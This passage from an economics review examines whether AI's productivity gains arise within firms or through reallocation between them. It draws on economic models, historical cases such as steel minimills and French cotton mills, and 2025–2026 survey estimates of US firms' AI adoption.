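where q is the firm's output relative to the economy's, and ε sets how quickly customers become less sensitive to price as the firm grows. Firooz and colleagues set σ at 7.21 and ε at 1.73. A firm with q = 1 then charges about 16 percent more than its marginal cost, and a firm four times that size charges about 24 percent more. A growing firm therefore keeps some of what AI saves it, and its customers get a smaller price cut. This slows the movement of business toward AI users.

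The price of AI also depends on demand. AI developers make AI from energy, which is in limited supply, and data, which other firms sell as a byproduct of producing goods. When more firms want AI, energy and data become more expensive, but more developers also enter the market, which lowers the price of AI.

If AI developers become more productive and AI gets cheaper, the firms that already use it, which are the large ones, can produce at lower cost and take business from other firms. But cheaper AI also leads some smaller firms to pay the fixed cost of adopting it and win back some of that business. When few firms use AI, the first effect is stronger, and the share of sales going to the top 10 percent of firms rises. As more firms adopt it, the second effect becomes stronger and the share falls. Firooz and colleagues put the turning point at an adoption rate of about 15 percent.

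The top 10 percent of firms also see their share of sales rise and then fall if AI becomes cheaper to adopt but costs the same to use, although for a different reason. A lower fixed cost makes little difference to firms that have already paid it. The first new adopters are in the top 10 percent, so their growth raises the group's share. Once firms outside the group begin to adopt, they take sales from it.

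Markups depend more on why AI is spreading. If AI itself is getting cheaper, the firms using it keep part of the saving, so the average markup keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. If only adoption is getting cheaper, the average markup rises at first and then falls as sales shift to smaller firms with lower markups. Firooz and colleagues find that markups rose most in US industries where AI hiring rose most, and infer that better and cheaper AI has mattered more than lower adoption costs.

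Firooz and colleagues compare within-firm gains with reallocation between firms only when they consider a subsidy that pays AI users a percentage of their revenue. People are best off with a subsidy of about 3 percent, which benefits them as much as a 0.35 percent increase in consumption. The subsidy raises output per worker at firms that use AI, but it also leads smaller firms to adopt AI, which reduces the top firms' market share. Firooz and colleagues report that the within-firm gains outweigh the effect of this reallocation, so average productivity rises.

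This is weaker support for the within-firm channel than it may seem. In this exercise, reallocation lowers average productivity because it moves business from the most productive firms to less productive ones that have just adopted AI. The within-firm gains are larger than that loss, though average productivity falls if the subsidy is large enough. The exercise does not compare the within-firm gains with what the economy would gain if business moved toward the best users of AI.

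### How much weight the turning point can bear

Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration is likely to fall from now on, because about 18 percent of US businesses already use AI. That figure comes from the newer, broader question in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. But when they choose the model's parameters to match this figure and four other facts about the economy, the model produces an adoption rate of 15.2 percent. This is almost exactly at the turning point, so a small change in the parameters could put the economy on either side of it.

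The definition of an adopter matters for the same reason. An adopter in the model has paid a fixed cost and employs people with AI skills. Many firms in the survey have probably done neither, since Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms just subscribe to AI services. If only half of the surveyed adopters use AI as the model assumes, the adoption rate in the model's sense is 9 percent, and concentration should still be rising. Firooz and colleagues also cite a survey of senior executives in which about 70 percent of firms actively used AI, a rate that would be far past the turning point.

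The location of the peak also depends partly on the measure of concentration. As the fixed cost falls, new adopters add to the top group's sales if they belong to that group and take sales from it if they don't. When the top group is the top 10 percent of firms, the peak should therefore come somewhat above 10 percent adoption. Concentration in the top 1 percent also rises and then falls, but the same reasoning suggests that this peak should come earlier.

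A more serious problem for comparing the two channels is that the firms in the model are too similar. The standard deviation of log productivity is 0.1, so a firm at the 90th percentile is only about 1.3 times as productive as a firm at the 10th, well below the ratio of 1.92 that Syverson's survey reports for US factories. The 0.1 comes from estimates of how much an individual firm's productivity fluctuates, rather than how much productivity differs between firms.

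The model's productivity gaps are narrower than observed ones, but observed gaps include differences in prices and errors in the data. The model also gets the size of adopters about right, with 33.8 percent of workers employed at adopting firms, compared with 32 percent in the survey. It can do this with narrow gaps because customers in the model are very sensitive to price, so a small lead in productivity produces a large lead in sales. But moving a worker from a weak firm to a strong one raises output much less when the strong firm is only 1.3 times as productive, so reallocation can add little in the model, whatever AI does. Wider gaps would also put the weakest firms further below the adoption threshold, so those firms would probably take longer to win business back from the leaders.

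The model also holds the number of firms making goods fixed, so it leaves out entry and exit, which may turn out to be an important part of reallocation. It compares economies that have finished adjusting to different levels of AI, so it cannot show how many years pass between the first large firms' expansion and the smaller firms' recovery. Firooz and colleagues label their paper an incomplete draft, so the numbers may change. The idea that concentration can rise and then fall seems more reliable than the 15 percent figure.

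### Models in which the leaders stay ahead

In that model, smaller firms eventually adopt the same AI as everyone else and get the same kind of benefit. In other models, the lead lasts longer because something prevents rivals from following.

The simplest of these models describe superstar firms, the few highly productive companies that come to dominate an industry. David Autor and four colleagues developed the best-known version in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). In their model, firms already differ in productivity, and then customers become more sensitive to price, for example because they can compare more sellers. Suppose one firm is 1.92 times as productive as another and its prices are proportionally lower. If σ, which measures customers' sensitivity to price, is 2, the more productive firm earns 1.92 times as much revenue as the other. If σ rises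 to 5, it earns almost 14 times as much, even though neither firm has changed how it works.

Nearly all of the productivity gain in such a model comes from reallocation. This result depends on customers becoming easier to win and on the leader being able to grow without its costs rising. AI could make customers easier to win if people let software shop for them, or harder to win if firms used it to tailor products so closely to each customer that the products became difficult to compare.

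#### Software that cuts costs and discourages newcomers

De Ridder (2024), in *Market power and innovation in the intangible economy*, studies the effects of firms' investment in software and other intangible inputs. Software is expensive to develop or install but costs little to use for each additional unit of output, so it raises a firm's fixed costs and lowers its marginal cost. Some firms are better than others at using intangible inputs to lower marginal costs. The best can undercut their competitors' prices, which affects which firms innovate.

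Growth in the model comes from firms that invent a better version of something another firm sells and take over that firm's market. Suppose a newcomer's version is 10 percent better and costs $100 to make. The existing seller has used software to cut its cost to $85, and it charges $90. Customers will pay at most $99 for the newcomer's version, less than it costs to make, so it never reaches the market. Firms that foresee this spend less on research.

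When De Ridder fitted the model to French and US data, the spread of intangibles first raised productivity and then slowed its growth. The early gain occurs within firms, as those best at using software lower their costs. Growth later slows because reallocation fails, with better products no longer displacing worse ones. Both results depend on the assumption that some firms are persistently better at using intangibles and that other firms cannot buy this ability.

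AI only partly fits this economic model. In French data, De Ridder (2019) found that fixed costs rose significantly relative to variable costs when firms adopted large IT systems. A firm that rents an AI model and pays for each use has a variable cost instead, and its competitors can rent the same AI model on the same day. Redesigning the firm's processes around AI fits the economic model better, because it is a large one-time expense and some firms are much better at it than others.

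#### Efficient firms that spread into new markets

*A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) also predicts a boost to growth followed by a slowdown. It assumes that some firms are more efficient in a way that is hard to imitate. The overhead cost of running many product lines stops these firms from taking over the economy. If that cost falls, they move into more markets. AI might lower it by taking over some of the planning and supervision that make large companies hard to manage.

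Suppose an efficient firm runs ten product lines and can now manage fifteen. Productivity jumps in each of the five new lines because the firm replaces a less efficient producer, but this happens only once per line. As efficient firms expand, they compete with each other more often. In those markets they have no cost advantage over each other, so they have to charge lower markups and gain less from innovating. Less efficient firms also innovate less, because they find it harder to enter markets profitably. Growth ends up lower than it was at the start.

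In this model, reallocation accounts for most of the burst in productivity. The average markup in the economy rises because more sales go to firms with high markups, even though individual firms' markups eventually fall. Aghion and colleagues point to a similar pattern in US wages. Sales have shifted toward firms that pay workers a low share of revenue, while that share has risen within individual firms.

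Their result would be much weaker if rivals could copy the efficient firms, so it matters whether AI spreads know-how or only helps firms that already have it. If a small company could get a useful answer from an AI model about how the best-run company in its industry handles purchasing, the leaders' efficiency would be easier to imitate.

#### Data that improve a firm's own AI

A leading firm might also stay ahead because having more customers gives it more data, which improves its AI and attracts still more customers. Firooz and colleagues test this in a version of their model where firms can train AI on their own data, and find that concentration still rises and then falls as AI spreads.

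The model's setup may explain why the feedback is not stronger. Data help firms that were more productive to begin with, since they get more output and therefore more data from each worker. But a firm that doubles its output also needs twice as much AI, AI-skilled staff and ordinary labor, so its cost per unit stays the same even though it collects twice as much data. In practice, a company can use the same customer records to improve every sale it makes, so its cost per unit might well fall as it grows. A model with that feature could give the leader a lasting advantage, and reallocation would then matter more.

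Firooz and colleagues also describe research suggesting that the effect of data depends on which technology improves. Roxana Mihet, Kumar Rishabh and Orlando Gomes found that when computing became cheaper, as it did with the launch of Amazon's cloud service, large firms with a lot of data benefited most and concentration rose. Better methods for processing raw data, such as those behind large language models, helped smaller firms that used less AI, and concentration fell.

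Brodzicki (2024), in *Heterogeneous Firms and AI Adoption*, also finds that the outcome depends on how much other firms benefit from a leader's AI. In this model, firms that don't adopt AI still gain something as the technology spreads. If these indirect benefits are weak and adoption has a high fixed cost, the industry becomes strongly concentrated, especially if AI progress is self-reinforcing.

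### AI that speeds up learning inside firms

Beraja and Talamàs study the opposite possibility, that AI helps new firms to do what established firms already do well. A young firm takes years to build organization capital, and many close before they manage it. Beraja and Talamàs suppose that AI changes two things. Young firms become, on average, as capable as the survivors among them would have been on reaching maturity. People who start firms can also tell in advance which projects would fail early, so they no longer start those. The change in the economy's output is then

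output after / output before = (size ratio × lifespan ratio)^(1−ν)

The size ratio compares the size of mature firms with that of the average firm, and the lifespan ratio compares how long they are expected to last. The number ν measures how much a firm's output rises when it adds workers. Beraja and Talamàs use the standard value of 0.75, so a firm that doubles its workforce produces about 68 percent more.

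The ratios for size and lifespan come from Census data on US establishments in 2023. Establishments more than 46 years old were about 2.7 times as large as the average one and could expect to last 68 years in total, compared with about 10 for the average. Multiplying 2.7 by the lifespan ratio of roughly 7 and raising the result to the power of 0.25 gives about 2.08, so output would more than double. If AI only let firms skip their first 20 years of learning, output would rise by about 60 percent, and if it let them skip only the first five, by about 22 percent.

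Most of the doubling comes from having more firms. According to an earlier version of the paper, longer lifespans alone account for 58 percent of the increase, higher productivity alone for 26 percent, and the interaction between them for the rest. The number of new firms each year is fixed in the model, so if firms last seven times as long, there are eventually seven times as many. The same workers are then spread over more firms, and each worker adds more because the firms are smaller.

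That result depends heavily on what limits the number of firms. Beraja and Talamàs note that if the limit is the number of people able to manage a firm, longer lifespans cannot lead to more firms. The gain is then about 28 percent from the productivity effect, plus whatever comes from the weakest firms closing earlier. The gain also depends on how similar firms' products are. If products differ and firms have constant returns, the exponent becomes 1/(σ−1), which is 0.25 when σ is 5. With the σ of 7.21 that Firooz and colleagues use, the exponent is 0.16 and output rises by about 60 percent instead of doubling.

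The model's gains come through both channels. Young firms get better at what they do, which is a within-firm gain, and better firms replace worse ones among those that open, which is reallocation through entry. But workers in the model move freely until every firm has the same output per worker. Standard decompositions of labor productivity would therefore show no reallocation, even though much of the gain comes from changes in which firms open and survive. A decomposition of TFP could give a different answer, because firms still differ in organization capital.

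The estimates show how much output could gain if faster learning worked completely. They leave out the cost of adopting AI, the time it takes, and new firms that succeed by making old ones obsolete, which is how growth happens in De Ridder's model. In an economy where that is common, mature firms survive partly because nobody has yet invented something better, so making firms last longer would not always be an improvement. Young firms may also stay small for reasons other than inexperience. If a lack of credit or some other barrier raised their labor costs by 20 percent relative to mature firms, the estimated output gain would be 75 percent rather than 108 percent.

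Even so, the calculation shows a possible benefit that measures of AI's usefulness for individual tasks don't capture. Beraja and Talamàs compared each industry's potential gain from faster learning with a common measure of how much of its work a large language model could speed up, and found almost no correlation. Couriers had the most to gain, although language models can help with relatively little of their work.

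### Evidence that would separate the models

Several of these models predict that in the early years of AI, the most productive firms benefit first and their share of sales grows. An increase in concentration now would therefore fit both Aghion and colleagues' model and, if adoption is still low, Firooz and colleagues' model. Fewer firm openings and closures would be a bad sign in De Ridder's model, because better products would not be reaching the market, but a good sign in Beraja and Talamàs's model, because people would have stopped opening firms that were going to fail.

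The predictions differ most clearly on what happens to firms that adopt AI late. If smaller firms pay to reorganize around AI and then achieve gains similar to the leaders', concentration should eventually fall and within-firm gains should make up most of the growth. If they spend the same amount and gain much less, the leaders have an advantage that is hard to buy. More of the growth would then have to come from market share moving to the leaders, and the models of Aghion and De Ridder suggest that growth could slow once the leaders had finished expanding.

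## How earlier technologies raised productivity

Economic models make different predictions about whether late adopters of a technology catch up with early ones. Researchers can check this for a few older technologies, using records of individual stores, mills and factories over many years. Much of the productivity gain in these cases came from new or more productive establishments replacing less productive ones. The reasons vary, and some may not apply to AI.

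### New stores in American retail

During the 1990s, US retailers adopted advanced inventory controls and began to sell online. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan tracked individual stores and found that virtually all of the sector's growth in labor productivity came from new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. Much of this growth came from national chains opening stores while independent shops with a single location closed.

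Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan report in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the study, that much of the movement of business between stores took place inside firms. Data on companies rather than stores would therefore show part of the growth as a within-firm gain.

The decomposition also does not separate stores that used the new systems from stores that did not, and a chain might have driven out a local shop through bulk buying alone.

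### Minimills and the American steel industry

In steel, researchers can tell which technology each plant used. A traditional integrated mill makes iron from ore and coke in a blast furnace, then turns it into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace and can run efficiently at a much smaller scale. In *Reallocation and Technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) used census records of US steel plants from 1963 to 2002 to measure how minimills affected the industry's total factor productivity (TFP). They corrected for differences in plants' prices, and the mix of steel products barely changed over the period, so rising productivity is unlikely to reflect higher markups or better products.

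The steel industry's TFP rose by 22 percent. Minimills were about 7.5 percent more productive than integrated mills, so the industry's productivity rose as they gained market share. This shift explains only part of the growth, which Collard-Wexler and De Loecker trace to four sources.

| Source of TFP growth, 1963–2002 | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Output moving from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
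| Minimills becoming more productive | 28% |
| Output moving between integrated mills, including openings and closures | 30% |
| Integrated mills becoming more productive | 19% |

Reallocation, the first and third rows, accounts for about half of the growth. (The study's abstract puts the first row at a third, but the decomposition gives 23 percent.) Reallocation's share depends on the formula. An Olley-Pakes decomposition, which compares snapshots of the industry, attributes only 29 percent of growth to reallocation, partly because closing a weak plant raises the simple average of productivity, and the formula counts some of that gain as improvement inside plants. When Collard-Wexler and De Loecker followed individual plants, the share attributed to improvement inside plants fell from 71 to 43 percent.

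Their estimates also depend on measuring productivity carefully. With a simpler statistical method, which ignores that managers choose their inputs knowing how productive their plant is, the figure in the first row of the table falls from 23 to 10 percent. Studies of AI that use cruder data could understate reallocation in the same way.

#### How the older mills caught up

By 2002, integrated mills were on average as productive as minimills. Their combined TFP had risen by 24 percent, compared with 10 percent for minimills. Improvement inside the integrated mills accounts for only about 9 of those 24 points. Most of the rest came from weak mills closing and stronger ones taking a larger share of output.

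Whether a mill closed depended largely on what it made. Minimills could at first produce only lower-quality steel, such as bars. Their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002, but they still made only about 15 percent of sheet steel in 1997. Integrated mills that specialized in bars were already less productive than those that specialized in sheet, and they now also faced a cheaper competitor. Across the industry, only a third of all plants survived until 2002, and a plant that made only sheet in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive than one that made only bars.

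This is reasonable evidence that minimills drove out the weaker integrated mills, but the evidence that minimills themselves were more productive is stronger. Among integrated mills alone, the estimated advantage of making sheet is about the same size, but the estimate is based on only 78 plants and falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Imports were also rising, but Collard-Wexler and De Loecker calculate from the relationship between imports and productivity across US manufacturing that foreign competition could explain at most a third of the steel industry's productivity growth.

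Better management at the companies that built minimills does not seem to explain why minimills were more productive. Minimills were 8.4 percent more productive than integrated mills owned by the same company in the same year. Companies that owned both kinds of plant produced 43 percent of the industry's output, so some of the shift in market share between plants must have taken place within companies, as in retail.

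Markups fell during the shift, from an average of 1.8 to 1.1 at minimills and from 1.4 to about 1.2 at integrated mills, so the industry did not become less competitive. In the superstar-firm model, by contrast, reallocation concentrates sales at a few companies. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that the lower prices due to minimills were worth $9 billion to $11 billion a year to steel buyers, in 1997 dollars. The estimate leaves out what workers lost as the industry's workforce fell from about 500,000 in 1960 to 100,000 in 2000.

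### French cotton mills and the problem of reorganization

Minimills used a better process, but in French cotton spinning, productivity varied enormously among factories that had all adopted the new technology. Before mechanization, people spun cotton at home. The new machines needed water or another outside source of power, and their operators needed closer supervision, so owners had to build factories. Several French manufacturers sold the machines, and it was widely known how they worked, but nobody had much experience designing or running a spinning mill.

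Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied this period using plant records from around 1800 and the 1840s, which they collected by hand from French archives. For comparison, they included metallurgy and papermaking, which had operated in plants for centuries. Those industries were also adopting new techniques, such as using coal instead of charcoal, but could fit them into their existing ways of working.

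The productivity of mechanized spinning mills rose by 82 percent between 1806 and 1840, or about 1.8 percent a year. This does not include the initial gain from replacing hand spinning with machines. In 1806 productivity varied widely between mills, and many were far below the rest. By 1840 those weak mills had disappeared, almost entirely because they had closed and more productive mills had opened. Productivity also grew by 68 percent in metallurgy and 33 percent in papermaking, but in those industries it rose across the whole range, from the weakest plants to the strongest.

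Juhász and colleagues attribute the weak mills to the way different parts of a factory depend on each other. Suppose a mill's output is its full potential multiplied by separate scores for its layout, its power supply and the supervision of its workers. A mill that scores 90 percent on all three reaches 73 percent of its potential. If it scores 90 percent on two but 40 percent on the third, it reaches only 32 percent. While good methods are still unknown, many mills will get at least one of the three badly wrong.

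The design of the mill buildings fits this account. Early mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, while later mills were much more alike in design. Early mills also tended to be more productive if they were near highly productive ones, which suggests that owners learned from their neighbors. This pattern was absent in the other two industries, and it faded in spinning once good methods were widely known.

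Newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after an adjustment for their newer machinery. This is hard to explain if owners were learning how to operate the machines, because the oldest mills had the most practice and should have had an advantage.

Learning caused this growth, although a decomposition would count most of it as reallocation because weak mills closed and better ones opened. Knowledge spread from one owner to another, and people who had not yet built a mill could use it most easily, because an owner in 1815 could do little to change the number of floors in an existing one.

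### Robots and the customers of rival firms

Robots can move business between firms as well as raise productivity within them, even though a factory can usually install them without moving to a new building. In *Competing with Robots*, Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) identified 598 robot adopters among about 55,000 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Adopters were about 1 percent of the firms but employed about a fifth of the workers.

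Hours worked at firms that adopted robots grew by about 11 percent relative to other firms. A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in the firm's own employment and a 2.1 percent fall in its value added. Across whole industries, a 20-percentage-point increase in adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment, even though the adopters were hiring. Some of the adopters would probably have grown faster anyway, so these figures don't measure the effect of robots precisely.

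Economists call it business stealing when a firm grows by taking customers from its rivals. This makes comparisons between adopters of a technology and non-adopters a misleading guide to the industry's gains. Suppose firms A and B each have 100 workers and sell 100 units. A installs robots, hires 10 more workers and sells 120 units, 10 of which B would otherwise have sold. B keeps all its workers for now but sells only 90 units.

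| | Units per worker before | Units per worker after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopter) | 1.00 | 1.09 | +9% |
| B (non-adopter) | 1.00 | 0.90 | −10% |
| Industry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

A researcher who compared the two firms would find that robots had raised A's productivity by 19 percentage points relative to B's. Yet the industry now makes 210 units with 210 workers, so its productivity has not changed. The comparison counts the sales that moved from B to A twice, as a gain for A and as a loss for B. If B later lets 10 workers go, the industry makes 210 units with 200 workers and its productivity is up 5 percent, still far less than the comparison suggested.

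Other firms may also not gain as much as the first adopters did, because part of A's growth came at B's expense. Once B has robots too, A may lose the customers it took from B. The same problem could well affect research on AI. In the study by Acharya and colleagues, for example, TFP fell at firms that had not adopted AI.

### Startups first, faster growth later

Each of these cases covers a single technology. In a 2021 study, Foster and colleagues found a more general sequence, in which a surge of startups leads first to wider productivity gaps and later to faster growth. They were testing Michael Gort and Steven Klepper's 1982 proposal that a major innovation sets off a period of experimentation by new firms.

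Foster and colleagues used the rate at which new firms opened, or the startup rate, as a rough sign of innovation. They divided the 1990s to 2013 into three-year periods and compared changes in productivity, measured as sales per worker, across industries whose startup rates had risen by different amounts. They adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected the whole economy. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-percentage-point increase in an industry's startup rate.

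| Effect | High-tech industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity dispersion, next three-year period | +0.93 | +0.56 |
| Productivity dispersion, following period | −0.79* | −0.08* |
| Annual productivity growth, next three-year period | −0.52* | −0.79 |
| Annual productivity growth, following period | +1.14 | +0.87 |

*Dispersion is the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles, in log points. Growth is in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.*

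When startups increase in years one to three, productivity differences between firms are wider in years four to six and productivity growth is faster in years seven to nine. The pattern is strongest in high-tech industries, which include computing, communications and biotechnology. The evidence that the differences narrow again is weak, because neither of the two estimates of this narrowing is statistically significant.

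The early slowdown also cancels out much of the later gain. Over both periods combined, each extra percentage point of startups leaves sales per worker about 2 percent higher in high-tech industries and about 0.2 percent higher elsewhere. The estimates stop after nine years, so they would miss any later benefits, but they suggest that a wave of startups outside high-tech industries may do little for productivity in its first decade.

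The first study measured productivity as sales per worker, which is crude. But the later manufacturing study by Cunningham and colleagues also supported the sequence, using both TFP and labor productivity and taking its growth figures from official statistics. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be only a result of the first study's measure.

#### The pattern after 2000

In the 1990s, startups, productivity gaps between firms and productivity growth all rose in US high-tech industries. Much of the growth came from workers becoming more concentrated at the more productive firms. Startups' share of high-tech employment peaked around 2000 and then fell, and productivity growth fell too. The gaps between firms widened even faster, though under the earlier pattern they should have narrowed as the wave of experimentation ended.

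A shortage of new ideas might explain why there were fewer startups and less growth, but not why the productivity gaps between firms widened. Foster and colleagues suggest that something may have been stopping productive firms from expanding and weak ones from shrinking.

### Why productive firms now grow less

Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, studied why jobs were moving between US firms less than they used to. Their data supported the explanation that firms' hiring had become less responsive to changes in their productivity. After 2000, highly productive firms were less likely to expand than before, and unproductive ones were less likely to shrink or close. Changes in firms' productivity had also become more varied, which counted against the other explanation, that firms had become more alike and workers had less reason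 to move.

A firm that gains a large productivity lead from AI may therefore attract fewer workers than it once would have. Suppose a firm that is 20 percent more productive than its rivals used to gain two percentage points of its industry's workers each year and now gains only one. Its lead would have to double to 40 percent for reallocation to add as much to the industry's productivity as before. Decker and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the weaker response has held back productivity growth.

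Nobody has established why firms respond less. Haltiwanger (2023), in *Whither Technological Innovation, Business Dynamism, and Productivity Growth?*, lists several possibilities, including greater economic uncertainty and the slower spread of know-how between firms. Occupational licensing and agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor make it harder for growing firms to hire. Markups have also risen, especially at large firms, and a firm that keeps its cost savings as profit gives new customers less reason to switch to it.

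Slower innovation may still have played a part, since fewer people will start firms if there are fewer innovations to build on. In *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) find evidence for both explanations of slow US productivity growth since about 1970. The two are hard to separate because startups both produce innovations and respond to them.

#### The rise in new businesses since 2020

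The decline in startups may have started to reverse during the pandemic. In July 2023, applications for new businesses that seemed likely to hire workers were still more than 30 percent above their 2019 level, according to Haltiwanger. Decker and Haltiwanger reported the same year that the number of new businesses with employees had also risen, which means many of the applications had led to real firms.

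Some of this growth was in online retail and reflected changes in how people shopped and worked. But applications also surged in information and in professional, scientific and technical services, the two sectors that contain most new AI companies. Haltiwanger expects the full effects to take several years to appear. Most young firms fail or stay small, so the outcome depends on the few that grow very fast. He also doubts that whatever held back startups before the pandemic has entirely disappeared.

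In high-tech industries in the 1990s, the rise in startups came six to nine years before the rise in productivity. With the same delay, firms that opened in 2020 would begin to raise productivity growth between 2026 and 2029. AI will be spreading through the economy in the same years, so the cause of any faster growth would be difficult to identify. Some of it could come from businesses that opened before current AI models existed, although many of those businesses will also be using AI.

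### How far these cases apply to AI

The most obvious difference from steel is that a firm can rent AI. The minimill process could spread only as companies built new plants, whereas an established company can start using an AI model on the same day as a startup. This should make within-firm gains more important than they were in steel, particularly where AI fits into existing work, as new techniques did in French papermaking.

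Access to the technology may not be enough, though. Any French mill owner could buy spinning machines, but the mills still differed enormously in productivity because the owners did not know how to organize them. Companies that redesign their work around AI could make similar mistakes, such as dividing tasks badly between staff and software. These mistakes should be easier to correct than a badly designed mill building, since a company can rewrite a procedure in weeks. But replacing an old computer system or persuading managers to give up their departments can take an existing company much longer, and a startup doesn't have to do either.

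Renting AI could also make reallocation faster. Minimills first opened commercially in the late 1950s and took until about 2000 to capture half the market. A software company or online tutoring service that uses AI well may be able to take on more customers just by paying for more computing, while a restaurant or nursing home would still need new premises and more staff. Reallocation is therefore likely to have its strongest effects in services delivered online, provided customers are willing to switch. The weaker response of US firms since 2000 is a reason to expect less reallocation than the technology alone would allow. As in retail, some of it may occur between workplaces of the same company.

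The best-documented cases probably overstate how much reallocation to expect from AI. Steel and cotton spinning are easy to study because the new technology came with a new kind of plant, so old and new producers look different in the records. But a technology that comes with a new kind of plant is also more likely to spread by new plants replacing old ones. When a technology spreads through existing workplaces, as coal did in French metallurgy, it is much harder to see who adopted it and what they gained. The estimate that reallocation produced about half of the steel industry's growth is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for AI, unless most established firms turn out to be unable to reorganize.

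## What surveys and spending records show about which firms use AI

Estimates of the share of US firms using AI at the end of 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent. Most of the difference comes from what researchers counted as use, whom they asked and how they weighted the answers. The surveys agree much more closely on which firms use AI more than others, and on how few use it heavily.

### The Census Bureau's count

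The Business Trends and Outlook Survey reaches the widest range of firms. The Census Bureau sends it to about 1.2 million businesses with employees, each of which answers once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey's second set of detailed AI questions and counts a firm as an adopter if it had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms were adopters, and they employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50 to 60 percent. About 117,000 businesses replied, a tenth of those asked, and those that didn't reply may use AI more or less than those that did.

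Adoption has risen since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a rate of 24.6 percent for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1. Between those dates, the Census Bureau changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order. The first survey with the new wording gave 24.2 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

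The programmer Simon Willison plotted the Bureau's figures by firm size just before the Bureau published its first results under the new wording. The rates below are averages over the six surveys up to early October, taken from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

| Employees | Share of firms using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
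| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are about as likely to use AI as firms ten times their size, and the rate rises steadily with size only above 50 employees. Between the start of 2026 and October, the share of the largest firms using AI rose from about 30 to 41 percent, while the share of all firms rose from about 18 to 23 percent. The gap widened from about 12 to 17 percentage points, although both rates rose by roughly a third.

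AI use varies even more by industry than by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in information and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, an earlier paper based on the same survey, found that in late 2023 and early 2024, young firms were more likely than older ones to use AI. When it counted workers instead of firms, the rate of use was higher among both the youngest and the oldest firms than among those in between.

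Most adopters use AI in only a small part of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about. Sales and marketing was the most common function (52 percent of adopters), followed by strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common.

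Adoption is now 25 percent, above the turning point of about 15 percent in the model by Firooz and colleagues. But the model assumes that adopters have reorganized around AI. If only half of them have, the comparable figure is 12.5 percent, which is still below the turning point.

### Why executives report much higher rates

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The share was 59 percent in Australia, 65 percent in Germany, 71 percent in Britain and 78 percent in the United States. The US answers came from a monthly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

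*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent adoption rate with the Census Bureau's 18 percent and attributes much of the difference to sampling and weighting. The Census figure counts every firm equally, whereas the Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment, so its figure is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with at least 250 employees, which are 0.9 percent of US firms but have 56 percent of the jobs, therefore count for much more in the Atlanta Fed figure.

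Weighting can't be the main reason, though. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap.

Wording probably explains a good part of the rest. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about AI use in the past two weeks. The executives saw a list of technologies, including text generation, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked those their firm was currently using. A manager who knows that someone in marketing makes pictures with AI would tick a box on the list but might well answer no to the Census question. Allen adds that people who remember the Bureau's older, narrower question may still think only substantial use counts.

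Survey results also depend on who answers. About 70 percent of the Atlanta Fed's respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who Yotzov and colleagues argue know best what their firm is doing. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. But Allen suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, though nobody has measured this bias.

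| US estimate, late 2025 | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, each firm counted equally | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at the firm use AI in their tasks | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey of individuals | The person uses generative AI at work | 41% |
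| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | The firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | The firm uses any AI technology on the list | 78% |

The two figures of 41 percent are hard to reconcile. If 41 percent of individuals use AI at work, the share of people who work somewhere that *anyone* uses it must be higher, because many non-users have colleagues who use it. The two shares could be equal only if everyone used AI at every firm where anyone did. Either individuals overstate their use or, more likely, the people who fill in Census forms don't know about all of it. The executives' figure is therefore probably the better guide to where AI is available, and the Census figure to how many firms use it in a particular part of the business.

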